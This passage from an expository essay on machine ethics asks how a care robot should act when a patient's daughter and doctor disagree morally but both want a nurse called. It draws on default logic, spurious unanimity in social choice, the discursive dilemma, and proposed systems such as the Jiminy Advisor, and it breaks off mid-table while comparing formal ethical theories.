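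A program can recover the difference if it keeps the extensions. The following labels are an illustration built from the definitions of default logic and the two reasons for rejection, and are not Schuster's own proposal:

- *Accept* a sentence if every extension contains it and neither reason for rejection applies.
- *Suspend judgement* if the extensions disagree about the sentence, or if they all contain it but one of the reasons applies.
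- *Take no view* if no extension contains the sentence or its negation.

With these labels, the program accepts that Rykkje likes skating and leaves open whether he is Dutch. Both extensions contain the conclusion that Nixon is politically extreme, but the program leaves this open too, because he may well be a moderate.

The label affects what other programs infer from the result. Suppose the program passes its results on the murder to a second program, which assumes by default that people have not killed anyone. If the first program has deleted the conclusion that Peter killed the victim, nothing opposes this default, and the second program infers that he did not. If the first program has marked the question as suspended, the second can leave it open. A criminal court might acquit Peter in either case, but a detective using the output needs to know whether the evidence has cleared him or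 whether two witnesses still need to be questioned.

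## What a shared verdict is worth when the premises are moral

Schuster and colleagues base their rule mostly on examples about matters of fact, such as where Carol lives or what colour a cup is. The rule rejects a floating conclusion if it does not follow from some plausible compromise, or if the conflict discredits the sources. The conflict over the refused dose is moral. The daughter thinks the patient's refusal should stand (H), the doctor thinks somebody should override it (O), and both want the robot to call the nurse (N). Whether the two tests count against N depends on why the robot consults the daughter and the doctor.

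Their views may be evidence about what is right, which the robot should weigh roughly as a court weighs testimony. They may instead be the preferences of people who have to live with the decision, and then the robot's task is closer to finding an option that suits them both.

### Epistemic and political solutions

The philosopher Pamela Robinson draws a similar distinction in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence* (2023), which asks how a machine should decide when its decision affects people who disagree morally. She starts with two easier cases. Alice and Bob both want to see a film, but Alice believes the cinema is open and Bob believes it is closed. A machine that can't look up the answer can use their opinions as evidence, and might put the chance that the cinema is open at one half. If it knows the cinema is closed, it has no reason to send them there out of respect for Alice's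 mistaken belief. Robinson calls this an epistemic solution because it aims at the truth.

Carla and Dan are planning a holiday together, but she wants to go cross-country skiing and he would rather snorkel. Neither is mistaken about anything, so the machine should look for a plan that is fair or that both can accept. Robinson calls this a compromise solution, but called it a political solution in an earlier conference paper with the same title (Robinson, 2021). The older name is less confusing here because "compromise" already has another meaning in Schuster and colleagues' rule.

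A moral disagreement might call for either kind of solution. Emma thinks that she and Fred should give their holiday money to charity, because people who can afford to help have a strong duty to do so. Fred thinks there is no such duty. Robinson adds that both would equally like a holiday and that both want to take it only if it is morally permissible. Their preferences are therefore the same, and giving away half the money would not settle whether the duty exists. But there is no agreed method for finding out who is right, which is a reason to look for something both can accept.

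Robinson also describes "moral solutions", which apply a theory or set of principles largely without regard to who believes what. She considers these the weakest because the designer either imposes a theory that some people reject or relies on an agreement about principles that may not exist.

Someone can believe in moral truth and still prefer a political solution. Robinson gives the example of a seat belt law, which some people think is morally required because it would save lives and others find repugnant because it restricts freedom. A machine could be unsure which side is right about the law but sure that a fair compromise is the right way to settle the matter. People may also disagree about how to settle it, and then the machine needs a way to handle that disagreement. Robinson concludes that the designer has to start somewhere and should choose the starting point with the least moral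 risk, which depends on how likely a choice is to be morally wrong and how much would be lost if it were.

### The two tests on the evidence reading

If the daughter's and the doctor's views are evidence, the right answer may be one that nobody on the ward has thought of. Waiting 15 minutes and offering the dose again is a serious alternative to both H and O. If waiting is right, the robot should not call the nurse yet. So the compromise test applies in full, and the robot has to estimate how likely some such alternative is to be right. According to Robinson, an option that every plausible moral theory permits carries very little moral risk. Calling the nurse meets a much weaker standard, since it only has the support of two people.

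The credibility test is harder to apply to moral disagreement. When two witnesses to the same killing describe different weapons, the contradiction is surprising, and a court will suspect that something is wrong with their evidence. Moral disagreement is much less surprising, since it can arise even between people with similar moral views who are trying hard to do the right thing. The robot therefore learns little from the disagreement between the daughter and the doctor about how reliable either of them is. But the frequency of moral disagreement may be a reason to have limited confidence in anyone's moral claims, including theirs. Robinson calls this the sceptical problem.

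A court can also check where its witnesses were standing and whether they had talked to each other. Robinson observes that people who disagree about a simple fact can agree on what good evidence looks like, while people who disagree morally often cannot. A designer who gives a medical ethicist's opinion more weight than a relative's has already taken sides in some of these disputes. The robot can at least check whether the daughter's and the doctor's opinions are independent. If both want the nurse only because this ward refers every problem to a nurse, their agreement is little better evidence than a single opinion.

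### A compromise that nobody holds

The compromise test gives a different result on the preference reading. The argument for this combines Robinson's distinction with the rule from Schuster and colleagues, and it appears in neither paper.

Suppose Carla wants to ski and Dan wants to snorkel. Either trip would take the couple abroad, so both want to renew their passports. They could compromise on a walking holiday at home, which would not require passports. If the two plans were rival predictions about where the couple will go, this third possibility would weaken the conclusion that they will need passports. But both have asked for passports, and neither wants to go walking. A travel agent who refused to start the paperwork because they might have preferred to walk would be acting on a wish that neither has.

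The refused dose works the same way. On the evidence reading, waiting fifteen minutes counts against N because it may be the right thing to do. On the preference reading, it counts against N only if somebody whose preferences matter wants the robot to wait. If nobody does, waiting only disappoints the daughter and the doctor. On this reading, it also doesn't matter that H and O can both be false, because the robot's premises are now that the daughter wants the refusal to stand and that the doctor wants somebody to override it. Both premises are true, and they conflict only because the robot can't give both people what they want.

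This argument covers only what someone should do on behalf of people who all want it done. It may resemble the idea that conflicting desires, unlike conflicting beliefs, do not cancel each other out. Schuster and colleagues rejected that idea partly because they would not conclude that Carol lives in College Park or Alexandria even if she wanted to live in both. But that conclusion is a prediction, and people often end up living somewhere other than where they wanted. If Carol and her husband each ask an estate agent for a home with a garage, the agent can look for one without predicting where they will live.

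The credibility test also loses most of its force, because the doctor's opposition gives the robot no reason to think the daughter has misreported what she wants.

Sometimes the only reason nobody supports a compromise is that nobody has suggested it. If the daughter and the doctor would both prefer to wait once the robot mentioned waiting, then calling the nurse was just the best option they had thought of. A robot that has time should therefore mention the alternatives before it acts.

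The robot must also consult everyone who has to live with the decision. The patient has refused the dose, and he may not want a nurse at his bedside either. If he counts as a party and objects to the call, N is no longer a shared verdict. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, argue that designers who combine people's views still have to make difficult moral choices about who has a say, how to find out what those people think, and how to combine the results. In this example, whether the patient is included may matter more than any of the logic.

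Finally, wanting something is a fairly weak reason for anyone else to provide it. The economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin makes this point in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015), using his own preference for reading over gymnastics as an example. It does not follow from this preference that he should read instead of exercising, or that the public should spend more on libraries. He thinks the preference would be no stronger a reason if everyone shared it. Robinson mentions other advantages of a shared verdict, namely that decisions everyone can accept help to avoid conflict, and that people may refuse to use a machine whose decisions they reject. These are good reasons to call a nurse when a patient's daughter and doctor both want one there, but they would not justify sedating a noisy patient in the next room because the same two people agreed on it.

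### Overlapping consensus and incompletely theorized agreements

Political philosophers and lawyers have also defended agreements between people who have different reasons. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls argued that a society whose citizens hold conflicting religious and philosophical views could remain just and stable through an overlapping consensus, in which citizens support the same principles of justice for reasons that come from their own views. A religious believer might support freedom of conscience because forced faith is worthless, and a secular liberal because people should run their own lives. Rawls distinguished this consensus from a truce, which lasts only until one side is strong enough to break it. In an overlapping consensus, each side supports the principles on moral grounds and would continue to do so if it gained power.

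An overlapping consensus exists only if people support the principles, whereas a single reasoner can derive a floating conclusion from two conflicting rules that nobody else has heard of. Rawls also counts only reasonable views, but in default logic a floating conclusion can follow from two appalling premises just as it can from two sensible ones.

The two kinds of agreement also differ in level, since Rawls wanted agreement on the basic principles of a society and N concerns one action on one evening. The daughter and the doctor could both support a right to refuse treatment and a right to medical care and still disagree about the dose. Robinson quotes the philosopher Iason Gabriel's suggestion that designers could align AI with human rights if there is a "global overlapping consensus" about them. She treats such agreement as a useful first step that will often leave some disagreement to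 deal with.

In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein observed that judges often agree on who should win a case, and perhaps on a narrow rule that explains the result, without agreeing on any general theory. Outside the courts, people may likewise agree on protecting endangered species for different reasons. Some feel a duty to nature, some want stable ecosystems, and others think an obscure plant might yield a medicine.

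This is closer to the refused dose, but the reasons for protecting species are compatible, so they could all belong to the same extension, and the conclusion would then not float. In the refused dose, H and O cannot both hold, so nobody can accept both the daughter's reason and the doctor's.

Sunstein also thought it useful for people to leave their theories unstated, because they can then cooperate without telling each other that their deepest beliefs are wrong. A machine can't derive a floating conclusion from unstated theories, since somebody has to write down the arguments before it can compare them. Leaving reasons unstated can also hide the fact that people agree only because one of them is badly mistaken.

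### The duel and the bridge

Economists often assume that if everyone in a society prefers one option to another, society should prefer it too. This is the Pareto principle. In an argument he first presented in 1997, Mongin objects that the principle ignores people's reasons. He calls agreement "spurious" when people have the same preference but conflicting reasons for it.

*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives the example of two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel to the death, although either could back out. For each of them, winning is worth 1, calling off the duel is worth 0 and losing is worth −5. Each should therefore fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is more than five in six, or about 83%. Both think their chance is at least 85%, which gives the duel an expected value of at least 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.1 for each of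 them, so both prefer to fight.

They can't both be right, because their chances of winning can't add up to more than 100%. If both thought the chances were even, each would expect a loss of 2. The two men disagree about who will win and about who should win, and together these disagreements lead them both to agree to the duel. Gilboa and colleagues argue that this agreement does not justify the duel, though they do not claim that society should forbid it.

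In Mongin's example, everyone in a poor country with old traditions wants a bridge to its rich, rapidly modernizing neighbour. Some expect the bridge to bring an influx of goods and people that will end the traditional way of life, which they consider backward. The others value that way of life and expect the bridge to add a little convenience without threatening it. An international organization is willing to build the bridge as soon as the people agree.

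Mongin thinks the two groups' agreement gives the organization no reason to build the bridge. The organization needs its own reasons, and a bare preference isn't one, so it has to look at the groups' reasons, which conflict. A person who shared the first group's forecast and the second group's values would oppose the bridge. Choosing between the groups' reasons would require a principle beyond the Pareto principle. The bridge might still be a good idea, but that would have to be shown on other grounds.

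Spurious agreement is also common. Mongin shows that in standard expected utility theory, it can arise whenever two people assign different probabilities to events and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways. They then agree on infinitely many choices for opposite reasons. A machine that searches a long list of possible actions for one that every party prefers may therefore find one that amounts to a bet between them.

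### What the nurse will do

The refused dose can be such a bet. Suppose the daughter wants the robot to call the nurse because she expects the nurse to confirm the refusal, and the doctor wants the same call because he expects the nurse to override it. The following values are invented:

| Party | Nurse confirms refusal | No call | Nurse overrides refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daughter | 1 | 0 | −3 |
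| Doctor | −3 | 0 | 1 |

If the daughter and the doctor are each 90% sure of getting the result they want, calling the nurse has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 for each of them. But each favours the call only if that chance is more than 75%, and two opposite results can't both be that likely. Once they learn how this nurse usually handles refusals, at least one of them will want the robot not to call her.

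This is a serious objection to relying on shared verdicts, and it also applies to the preference reading. People know what they want better than they know what will happen, and the daughter's request for the nurse depends on both. Even if the robot is right that she wants the call, it would be wrong to infer that the call will give her what she cares about.

### When the agreement survives

Gilboa and colleagues respond by counting unanimous preferences only when everyone agrees on the probabilities involved. This excludes the duel, as well as the call to the nurse in the example above. They prove that a version of the Pareto principle with this restriction makes society's values a weighted sum of individual values, and its beliefs a weighted sum of individual beliefs.

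But people can also agree on a probability and all be wrong for reasons an observer can detect. In Mongin's example, two people each draw a ball from an urn that contains mostly black balls and a few white ones. Each sees only their own ball and puts it back. An observer, who sees neither ball, asks both whether the number of white balls drawn is more likely to be odd or even. Someone who drew a black ball will say "even", because the other person probably drew black too, making the total zero. Someone who drew a white ball will say "odd", because it is probably the only one. If both say "odd", the observer can infer that both drew white balls, so the total is two and they are both wrong.

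The same thing could happen on a ward. Suppose a patient needs one tablet a day, and each of his two sons gives him one on about one visit in ten without telling anyone. Today both sons tell the robot they are 90% sure he has had exactly one tablet. Only a son who has given him a tablet would say this, so the patient has had two. A robot that averaged the sons' opinions would be 90% sure he had had exactly one.

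"He has had one tablet" is a floating conclusion here, since each son believes that he gave the tablet and his brother did not. As in the yacht example, each source can be right about his own part and wrong about the other's. The mistake disappears if the sons talk to each other. Mongin suspects that in more complicated cases people might have to share and revise their estimates more than once. He connects this with Robert Aumann's 1976 proof that two people who start from the same probabilities must end up with the same ones if each knows the other's current estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on. The duellists might go on disagreeing, since they may not have started from the same probabilities.

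Another response allows people's beliefs to differ. Under the condition that Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2012) propose in *No-Betting Pareto Dominance*, a unanimous preference counts if there is some single set of beliefs that would justify it for everyone involved, whether or not anybody actually holds those beliefs. They compare three trades:

- Mary prefers bananas and John prefers mangos, so they swap. They differ only in taste, and the swap is fine.
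- Ann thinks there is a two-thirds chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year, and Bob thinks there is a one-third chance. They bet a dollar each. No shared belief could make both of them expect to gain.
- Ruth is 90% sure that her start-up will succeed and be worth over $10 million. Tom thinks the chance is only 10%, but he invests $100,000 anyway. If he shared her optimism, he would be even keener to invest, so the deal passes.

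Failing this condition removes one argument for a bet, but does not necessarily make the bet worse than no bet. The paper contrasts this with a proposal by Markus Brunnermeier, Alp Simsek and Wei Xiong, which can rank not betting above betting even when everyone wants to bet. A robot that failed the condition could still call the nurse for another reason, such as the danger of a missed dose. The stronger proposal could count against the call itself.

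The robot could apply a stricter test by asking the daughter and the doctor whether they would still want the call if they knew what the nurse would do. The answer depends on how bad they think it would be to leave the patient with only a machine. The table keeps the earlier values for what the nurse might do and changes only the value that both parties give to making no call:

| Value of no call | Both want the call now | Some shared belief would justify it for both | Both want it whatever the nurse will do |
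|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes | No | No |
| −1.5 | Yes | Yes | No |
| −4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the middle row, if the daughter and the doctor both thought the nurse equally likely to confirm the refusal or override it, each would expect −1 from the call, which is better than the −1.5 from no call. But if the daughter knew that the nurse would override the refusal, she would expect −3 and would prefer that the robot not call. In the last row, each of them prefers even the result they fear to no call, so they would still agree on calling whatever they learned about what the nurse will do.

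Agreement this robust may not be a floating conclusion. If both parties think a machine should never settle a refusal by itself, they share a reason for calling the nurse, and N follows without H or O. Or their reasons may differ but be compatible, like people's reasons for protecting endangered species. For example, the daughter may think her father deserves to talk to a person, and the doctor may want someone to watch for symptoms. A designer who finds that N floats should therefore check whether the parties also have a reason for it that does not depend on their dispute.

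Mongin would not accept full information as a complete answer. In a second version of the bridge example, everybody knows that the bridge will destroy the traditional way of life and make poor people's lives more convenient. The "cynics" welcome the loss of tradition and regret the convenience, because poor people who are better off will demand more political influence. The "sentimentalists" welcome the convenience and regret the loss. Each group thinks the effect it welcomes outweighs the one it regrets, so both support the bridge. No new fact will change anybody's mind, but Mongin still considers the agreement spurious because the two groups' reasons are opposed.

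This version of the objection seems much weaker than the one about the duel, at least on the preference reading. Nobody in the country is mistaken about what the bridge will do. If the organization refuses to build it, both groups get an outcome they understand and consider worse. Mongin's observer has to decide whether the consequences are good overall, and the groups' agreement does not settle that. A robot trying to act acceptably for a group of people does not always have to answer that question, but it does when the action affects outsiders, such as the country's future inhabitants.

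Mongin also separates the Pareto principle from democratic sovereignty, the principle that political decisions are legitimate only if they come from the people. For strategic reasons, voters might unanimously elect a candidate whom some of them like least. The Pareto principle would not support the result, because the voters' preferences differ, but democratic sovereignty would. He thinks spurious agreement is probably a problem for democratic sovereignty too, but not a serious enough one to call it into question. This suggests that the robot is better justified in calling the nurse if the daughter and the doctor have authorized the call than if it has only calculated that their norms recommend it. Authorization also gives them a chance to ask what the nurse is likely to do.

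### Three judges

Groups can also face a choice between voting on their reasons and voting on what to do. Suppose a defendant must pay damages if a promise was legally binding and the defendant broke it. Three judges disagree:

| Judge | Was the promise binding? | Was it broken? | Must the defendant pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
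| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the judges vote on the final question, the defendant wins by two votes to one. If they vote on the two premises and then apply the law, the defendant loses. The majority's three answers are inconsistent even though each judge's own answers are consistent. Philosophers call this problem the discursive dilemma, and the version about courts is also called the doctrinal paradox. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no procedure, majority voting or otherwise, can accept every combination of consistent opinions, give each judge equal weight, treat every question in the same way, and always produce a complete and consistent set of answers.

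A floating conclusion reverses the pattern in the table, because the judges agree on the result but no ground for it wins a majority. Suppose three judges each believe a different account of how the defendant damaged a wall. The accounts are incompatible, but any of them would make the defendant liable. All three judges would order the defendant to pay, yet a court that voted on each account separately would reject them all by two votes to one and dismiss the claim.

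On the evidence reading, voting on the accounts separately can waste information. Suppose each of three judges favours a different account, giving it a probability of 80%, each of the other two 5%, and the possibility that the defendant did not damage the wall 10%. On average, each account has a probability of only 30%, but the probability that the defendant is liable is 90%. Rejecting the accounts one by one repeats the error that Ginsberg found in the directly sceptical method. The 90% is reliable only if the judges' estimates are, though, and three judges who are confident of three incompatible accounts may all have misread the evidence.

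The preference reading favours asking the parties about the action directly, because they have to live with it. If the robot asks the daughter and the doctor whether the refusal should stand, they disagree, and they disagree again about whether somebody should override it. If it asks whether to call the nurse, both say yes. Choosing which question to ask is one of the moral choices that Baum and Slavkovik say designers cannot avoid by combining people's opinions.

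Courts usually have to give reasons for their decisions, and the three judges would struggle to write a joint judgment about the wall. The robot would have a similar problem if the daughter later asked it to explain the call. It could tell her that she and the doctor had both wanted the nurse, but not whether her father's refusal should have stood.

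## How a machine can compute a shared verdict from several parties' norms

At three in the morning, the robot can't ask the daughter and the doctor whether they both want it to call the nurse, so it has to work from norms they gave it earlier. It needs a method for deriving an action from those norms, and which agreements it finds depends on the method.

### A procedure for the refused dose

The steps below apply the logic of floating conclusions to this task. They are an illustration and do not describe an existing system.

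1. *Write each party's norms as defaults and label them with the party's name.* The daughter holds that a refusal normally stands (H) and that a person must confirm it. The doctor holds that somebody should normally override a refusal when missing the dose is dangerous (O), and that only a person may do so.
2. *Fix the facts.* The patient refuses, missing the dose is dangerous, and a nurse is on duty.
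3. *List the actions the robot can carry out.* It can call the nurse (N), offer the dose again in fifteen minutes, leave the tablet by the bed, or do nothing.
4. *Compute each party's extensions.* The daughter has one, which contains H and N. The doctor has one, which contains O and N.
5. *Keep the actions that belong to every extension of every party.* Only N does.
6. *Look for reasons to reject the result.* These include a plausible compromise that doesn't lead to N, a fault that discredits both parties, and an agreement that depends on opposite predictions about the nurse.
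7. *Act, and record each party's reasons.* The record shows what the robot may still owe the party who is disappointed.

If no action survives step 5, or step 6 turns up a serious problem, the robot needs a fallback rule.

Several of these steps depend on the designer's judgement. Only undisputed facts belong in step 2. If the daughter thought the dose unimportant, the claim that there is a danger would belong with the doctor's norms. The rules that lead to N should also come from the parties. If the designer adds "a person must confirm every refusal" as a fact, N follows for the daughter even if she has never thought about nurses, and the robot attributes the designer's verdict to her.

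Another problem arises when a party's norms don't address an action. Suppose the care home is a third party, and its only relevant norm is that corridors should be quiet at night. Its extension contains nothing about calling the nurse, so a strict reading of step 5 removes N. With enough parties, almost any action will fail because some party's norms don't cover it. The designer can instead keep actions that at least one party's norms recommend and no party's norms forbid. This rule treats silence as permission and gives a shared verdict in the weaker sense.

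### Pooling the norms or keeping them apart

Steps 4 and 5 treat the parties separately. The robot could instead pool everyone's norms and compute the extensions of the combined set. Both methods produce N for the refused dose, but they can give different results when the parties disagree about more than one thing.

Suppose a resident's wife wants him to have his tablet at six (p) and his dinner at six (q). His dietitian rejects both p and q, and wants him to have both at nine. Both people accept "p if and only if q", because the tablet and the dinner arrive together on either plan. A robot that works out what follows from each position separately can conclude that it should put the tablet and the dinner on one tray.

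If the robot pools the norms, it has four defaults, for p, q, "not p" and "not q". It can settle the dispute about the tablet either way and the dispute about dinner either way, so it gets four extensions:

| Tablet | Dinner | Whose position | Same tray? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six | Six | His wife's | Yes |
| Nine | Nine | His dietitian's | Yes |
| Six | Nine | Nobody's | No |
| Nine | Six | Nobody's | No |

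"p if and only if q" fails in the two mixed positions, so the robot no longer has a reason to use one tray. In one of these positions, the resident takes his tablet three hours before he eats, which neither his wife nor his dietitian wants.

Whether the mixed positions matter depends on why the robot consults these two people. If it is looking for an arrangement that suits them, it can ignore a mixed position, which is like the walking holiday that neither Carla nor Dan had asked for. If their views are evidence about what is good for the resident, the robot should take a mixed position seriously, because his wife may be right about the tablet and his dietitian right about dinner.

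Pooling the norms loses the agreement here because they don't include the reason for it. If the tablet irritates an empty stomach, the designer can add a strict rule that it must be taken with food, which removes the mixed extensions.

Keeping the norms apart has the opposite weakness, because it can produce agreements that nobody cares about. If the wife also wants the curtains open at six and the dietitian wants them closed, they both accept that the tablet comes at six if and only if the curtains are open then. This connection has the same logical form as the one between the tablet and the dinner. The robot should act on such a connection only if somebody would object to breaking it.

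Pooling can also find verdicts that the other method misses, such as Smith's alternative service. Neither his country's norms nor his religion's require it on their own, but the pooled norms have only one extension, and in it he performs the service. Pooling takes more computation, though, because each unrelated disagreement multiplies the number of extensions, whereas each party still has one position when their norms are kept separate.

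### The Jiminy Advisor

The Jiminy Advisor, named after the cricket who serves as Pinocchio's conscience, is a proposed component that advises an autonomous system on moral questions. It represents each stakeholder by a set of norms and looks for an agreement among them. *Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2019) describes an early version with the example of a smart home that detects marijuana smoke in a teenager's room. The home can do nothing, alert the parents, or alert both the parents and the police. Its stakeholders are the family, the manufacturer and the legal system.

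The home first looks for an action that all the stakeholders regard as ethical, and takes it if there is one. Otherwise it builds arguments from their norms and its own observations. The example has five:

- A, from the parents: smoking marijuana is bad behaviour, parents should hear about bad behaviour, and once they have, nobody should alert the police.
- B, from the law: a minor who smokes marijuana is acting illegally, so somebody should alert the police.
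- C, from the manufacturer: a company should do good to its customers, so it should not report them to the police unless the law requires it.
- D, from the child: if the smoking is for a medical purpose, it does not follow that it is illegal.
- E, from the sensors: the smoking is recreational.

E defeats D, and B conflicts with both A and C. This leaves two preferred extensions, {B, E} and {A, C, E}. The home chooses between them using a ranking of values that puts legality first and health last. B appeals to legality and health, while A and C appeal to responsibility, privacy, autonomy, the good of consumers and health.

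Liao and colleagues consider two rules for comparing these sets of values. Under one rule, a set wins if, for each value in the other set, it contains a value that ranks at least as high. Legality outranks every other value, so B's side wins and the home alerts the police. The other rule in effect compares the lowest value on each side, which is health for both, so the two sides tie.

This version picks one extension, and any extension it picked would contain the floating conclusion. But the extension would also contain contested conclusions, and nothing would mark the floating one as shared. In the smart home case, the ranking obscures a less contested option. The home can alert the police only if it also alerts the parents, so both sides' preferred actions include alerting the parents. This conclusion would not float if the family's argument were written out in full, because B attacks only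 the last step of A and nothing attacks the step about telling the parents. A home that used sceptical reasoning would alert the parents and leave open whether to alert the police. In practice this would favour the family, at least for now, because the home would not call the police while the question was open.

In a later and fuller version, Liao, Pardo and colleagues (2023), in *The Jiminy Advisor*, divide the work into stages:

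1. If the situation is not ethically sensitive, the machine follows its ordinary program.
2. If every stakeholder's norms recommend the same available action, the advisor recommends it.
3. Otherwise, the advisor builds arguments from the norms and checks whether the relations between them already resolve the dilemma.
4. If they don't, it combines the stakeholders' norms and tries again.
5. If that also fails, it uses rules about which stakeholder takes precedence in the context.

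In their example of stage 2, a smart building that manages a hospital detects smoke. It can sound the fire alarm or alert the nurses' station. If all the stakeholders' norms recommend the alarm, the advisor recommends it without building any arguments.

This stage looks for a shared verdict party by party. N would pass even though H and O conflict, so the robot would never reach the later stages. But the advisor does not compare reasons at this stage, so N would also pass if the daughter and the doctor agreed only because they expected the nurse to do opposite things. To catch such spurious agreement, a designer would have to add the checks from step 6 of the procedure.

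Stage 4 pools the norms, which can help when one stakeholder's norm depends on information from another. In the smart home, the manufacturer objects to reporting customers unless the law requires it, but the manufacturer's own norms don't establish whether the law does. Once the legal norms are added, the exception applies and the manufacturer no longer objects to alerting the police.

Liao and colleagues acknowledge that the argument-based stages may leave two or more options equally justified, but the case of the refused dose would never reach those stages.

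They also discuss how to collect the norms. In the simplest form, a stakeholder fills in a table by ticking a recommended action for each situation. This is enough for stage 2, but it leaves out the reasons, so nobody can check later for a compromise or a shared mistake. A more advanced form uses two tables, one linking situations to features and the other linking features to actions. H and O would be features, since they stand between the facts about the patient and the call to the nurse, so two tables would preserve the disagreement behind N.

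Liao and colleagues support their 2023 design mainly with formal proofs about the argumentation system, which they illustrate with a smart speaker that may overhear a crime. They concede that stakeholders have to predict ethically sensitive situations, although designers can amend the norms later. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) notes that arguments may also make the machine's decisions easier to explain because they convey a notion of cause.

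### Rewriting the rules to find common ground

Another approach is to change the parties' rules until they no longer conflict. *Finding Common Ground for Incoherent Horn Expressions* (Ozaki, Rehman and colleagues, 2022) does this for Horn rules, which have the form "if all these conditions hold, then this follows" and can be processed quickly by computers. The paper assumes that a party who states a rule has not ruled out exceptions to it.

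In one example, a police robot finds a child smoking where smoking is forbidden. One party's rule is to call the police if there is illegal activity. Another party's rule is to alert the parents if the illegal activity is by a child. The parties agree that the robot should not do both. Since the rule about children is more specific, the method treats it as an exception and leaves it unchanged, but narrows the general rule so that the robot calls the police only if the offender is an adult.

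For larger sets of rules, the method repeats this step. It looks for two rules with incompatible results where the conditions of one guarantee the conditions of the other, then adds a condition to the more general rule that excludes the special case. It starts with clashes that don't depend on other unresolved clashes, to avoid adding conditions that later prove unnecessary.

Ozaki and colleagues define a common ground by six requirements:

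- The result must be coherent.
- If the parties' rules are already coherent together, the result must be equivalent to all of them.
- It must not directly oppose any party's rule.
- Each rule in it must follow from some party's rule.
- Each party's rule must survive at least in a weakened form.
- It must not contain irrelevant conditions, such as a rule that the robot calls the police only if its battery is low.

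They prove that if the combined rules contain no cycles, no redundant rules and no "conflicts" (clashes that no suitable extra condition can remove), a common ground exists and their method finds it in polynomial time. They also prove that if any of these restrictions is dropped, there may be no common ground. They illustrate the method with small examples and suggest applying it to people's choices in the Moral Machine experiment, an online survey about accidents involving driverless cars.

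The method uses classical logic and produces one revised set of rules, so it has no extensions to compare. What happens to N depends on how the designer writes the disagreement down. Applying the definitions to three versions of the refused dose gives:

| Daughter's rule | Doctor's rule | Result of the method | Call the nurse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| If he refuses, H | If missing the dose is dangerous, O | Keeps both rules unchanged | Yes, but the robot also derives both H and O |
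| If the refusal is dangerous, H | If the refusal is dangerous, O | Returns an empty set of rules | No |
| If he refuses, H | If he refuses and missing the dose is dangerous, O | Limits the daughter's rule to refusals that aren't dangerous | Yes, because of O alone |

In the first version, neither refusal nor danger implies the other, so the method finds nothing to repair. The rules contradict each other only when a patient refuses a dose that is dangerous to miss. In the second version, the rules have identical conditions, so the method cannot treat either as an exception to the other. Ozaki and colleagues take such a conflict as a sign that the parties are not ready for a common ground and should first consider whether their rules have exceptions. This is sensible when there is time, but the robot gets no instruction to call the nurse in the meantime.

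In the third version, N still follows, but it is no longer a floating conclusion, because the doctor's rule has the narrower condition and so overrides the daughter's. Parties who understood the method could therefore gain an advantage by writing narrow rules. A machine could still use the method first to resolve genuine exceptions, then compare extensions only for the disagreements that remain.

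### Wright's case for repairing the conflict

A robot that calls the nurse every time the daughter and the doctor disagree does not resolve their disagreement. Wright, in *A Deontic Logic for Programming Rightful Machines*, considers it a serious fault to leave conflicts within the law unresolved. Laws can conflict by accident, as when one law requires drivers to stop at stop signs, another forbids stopping in front of military bases, and a local agency puts up a stop sign in front of a base. Wright follows Immanuel Kant in holding that the laws a state enforces must be consistent and precise. A logic for machines should therefore expose such conflicts so that somebody with authority can resolve them.

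Wright's main example is a minor who has intentionally killed someone. One rule requires the court to punish killers, and another forbids it to punish minors. A sceptic who compares the extensions concludes only that there is a killer who is a minor. But the court will either punish her or not, and Wright argues that doing either without an authoritative ruling would wrong somebody.

To obtain a ruling, Wright uses answer set programming, in which a programmer writes down facts and rules and a solver finds the "answer sets", which correspond roughly to extensions. Each legal rule comes with a qualification that can switch it off. The example has three answer sets:

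- The rule about killers is qualified, so the court should not punish her.
- The rule about minors is qualified, so the court should punish her.
- Both rules are qualified, and nothing follows about punishment.

Wright then requires every answer set to contain a ruling, which eliminates the last one. The program must select one of the other two, and the qualification in that set shows which rule needs an exception. In another example, a person who was attacked and tried to retreat has shot someone dead. The rule against murder conflicts with the permission to use force in self-defence. Criminal law has long settled this conflict, so Wright adds self-defence to the murder rule as an explicit exception, and only one answer set remains.

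Applied to the refused dose, this encoding again produces three answer sets: one with H and N, one with O and N, and one in which both rules are qualified and none of H, O and N follows. The last set represents the possibility that both sides are wrong, which Horty complained that default logic leaves out. N is not in all three sets, so it is not a floating conclusion until the requirement for a ruling removes the last one, a consequence Wright does not discuss. That requirement serves the same function as Horty's disputed premise that one side must be right. A court has a reason to impose it because the court must decide the case, but the robot does not, since it could also wait and offer the dose again.

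This difference suggests a reply to Wright's objection. Wright's demand for consistency applies to laws that a public authority enforces, and a care robot has no such authority. On the Kantian view, private individuals should not settle disputed rights by their own judgement. A robot that chose between H and O would be doing something similar. Calling the nurse passes the question to someone better placed to answer it, and the rules can still be repaired later.

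The objection gets stronger over time. If the robot calls the nurse about the same dispute every evening for a month, the ward needs a policy on dangerous refusals, and each successful call makes it easier to put off writing one. With a record of each party's reasons, the robot can report how often the same two norms have clashed, and the managers can then decide which rule to qualify.

### How far formal moral theories agree

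When the parties are moral theories, a designer who is unsure which one is correct might have the machine act only on verdicts that several of them share. Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier (2018), in *Embedded ethics*, wrote formal versions of three theories and applied them to two dilemmas:

- The utilitarian version accepts a decision if both its good and its bad effects are preferable to those of the alternatives.
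- The deontological version ignores effects and accepts any decision that is good or neutral in itself.
- The doctrine of double effect accepts a decision if it is good or neutral in itself, its harms are not a means to its benefits, and its harms are proportionate to its benefits.

In the first dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody pushes a large man off a bridge into its path. In the second, a military drone has orders to destroy a missile launcher that threatens an ammunition factory. A missile is already heading for a supply shed near civilians. The drone can block the missile and be destroyed, or continue its mission and let the civilians come to harm. The results were:

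| Decision | Utilitarian | Deontological | Double effect |
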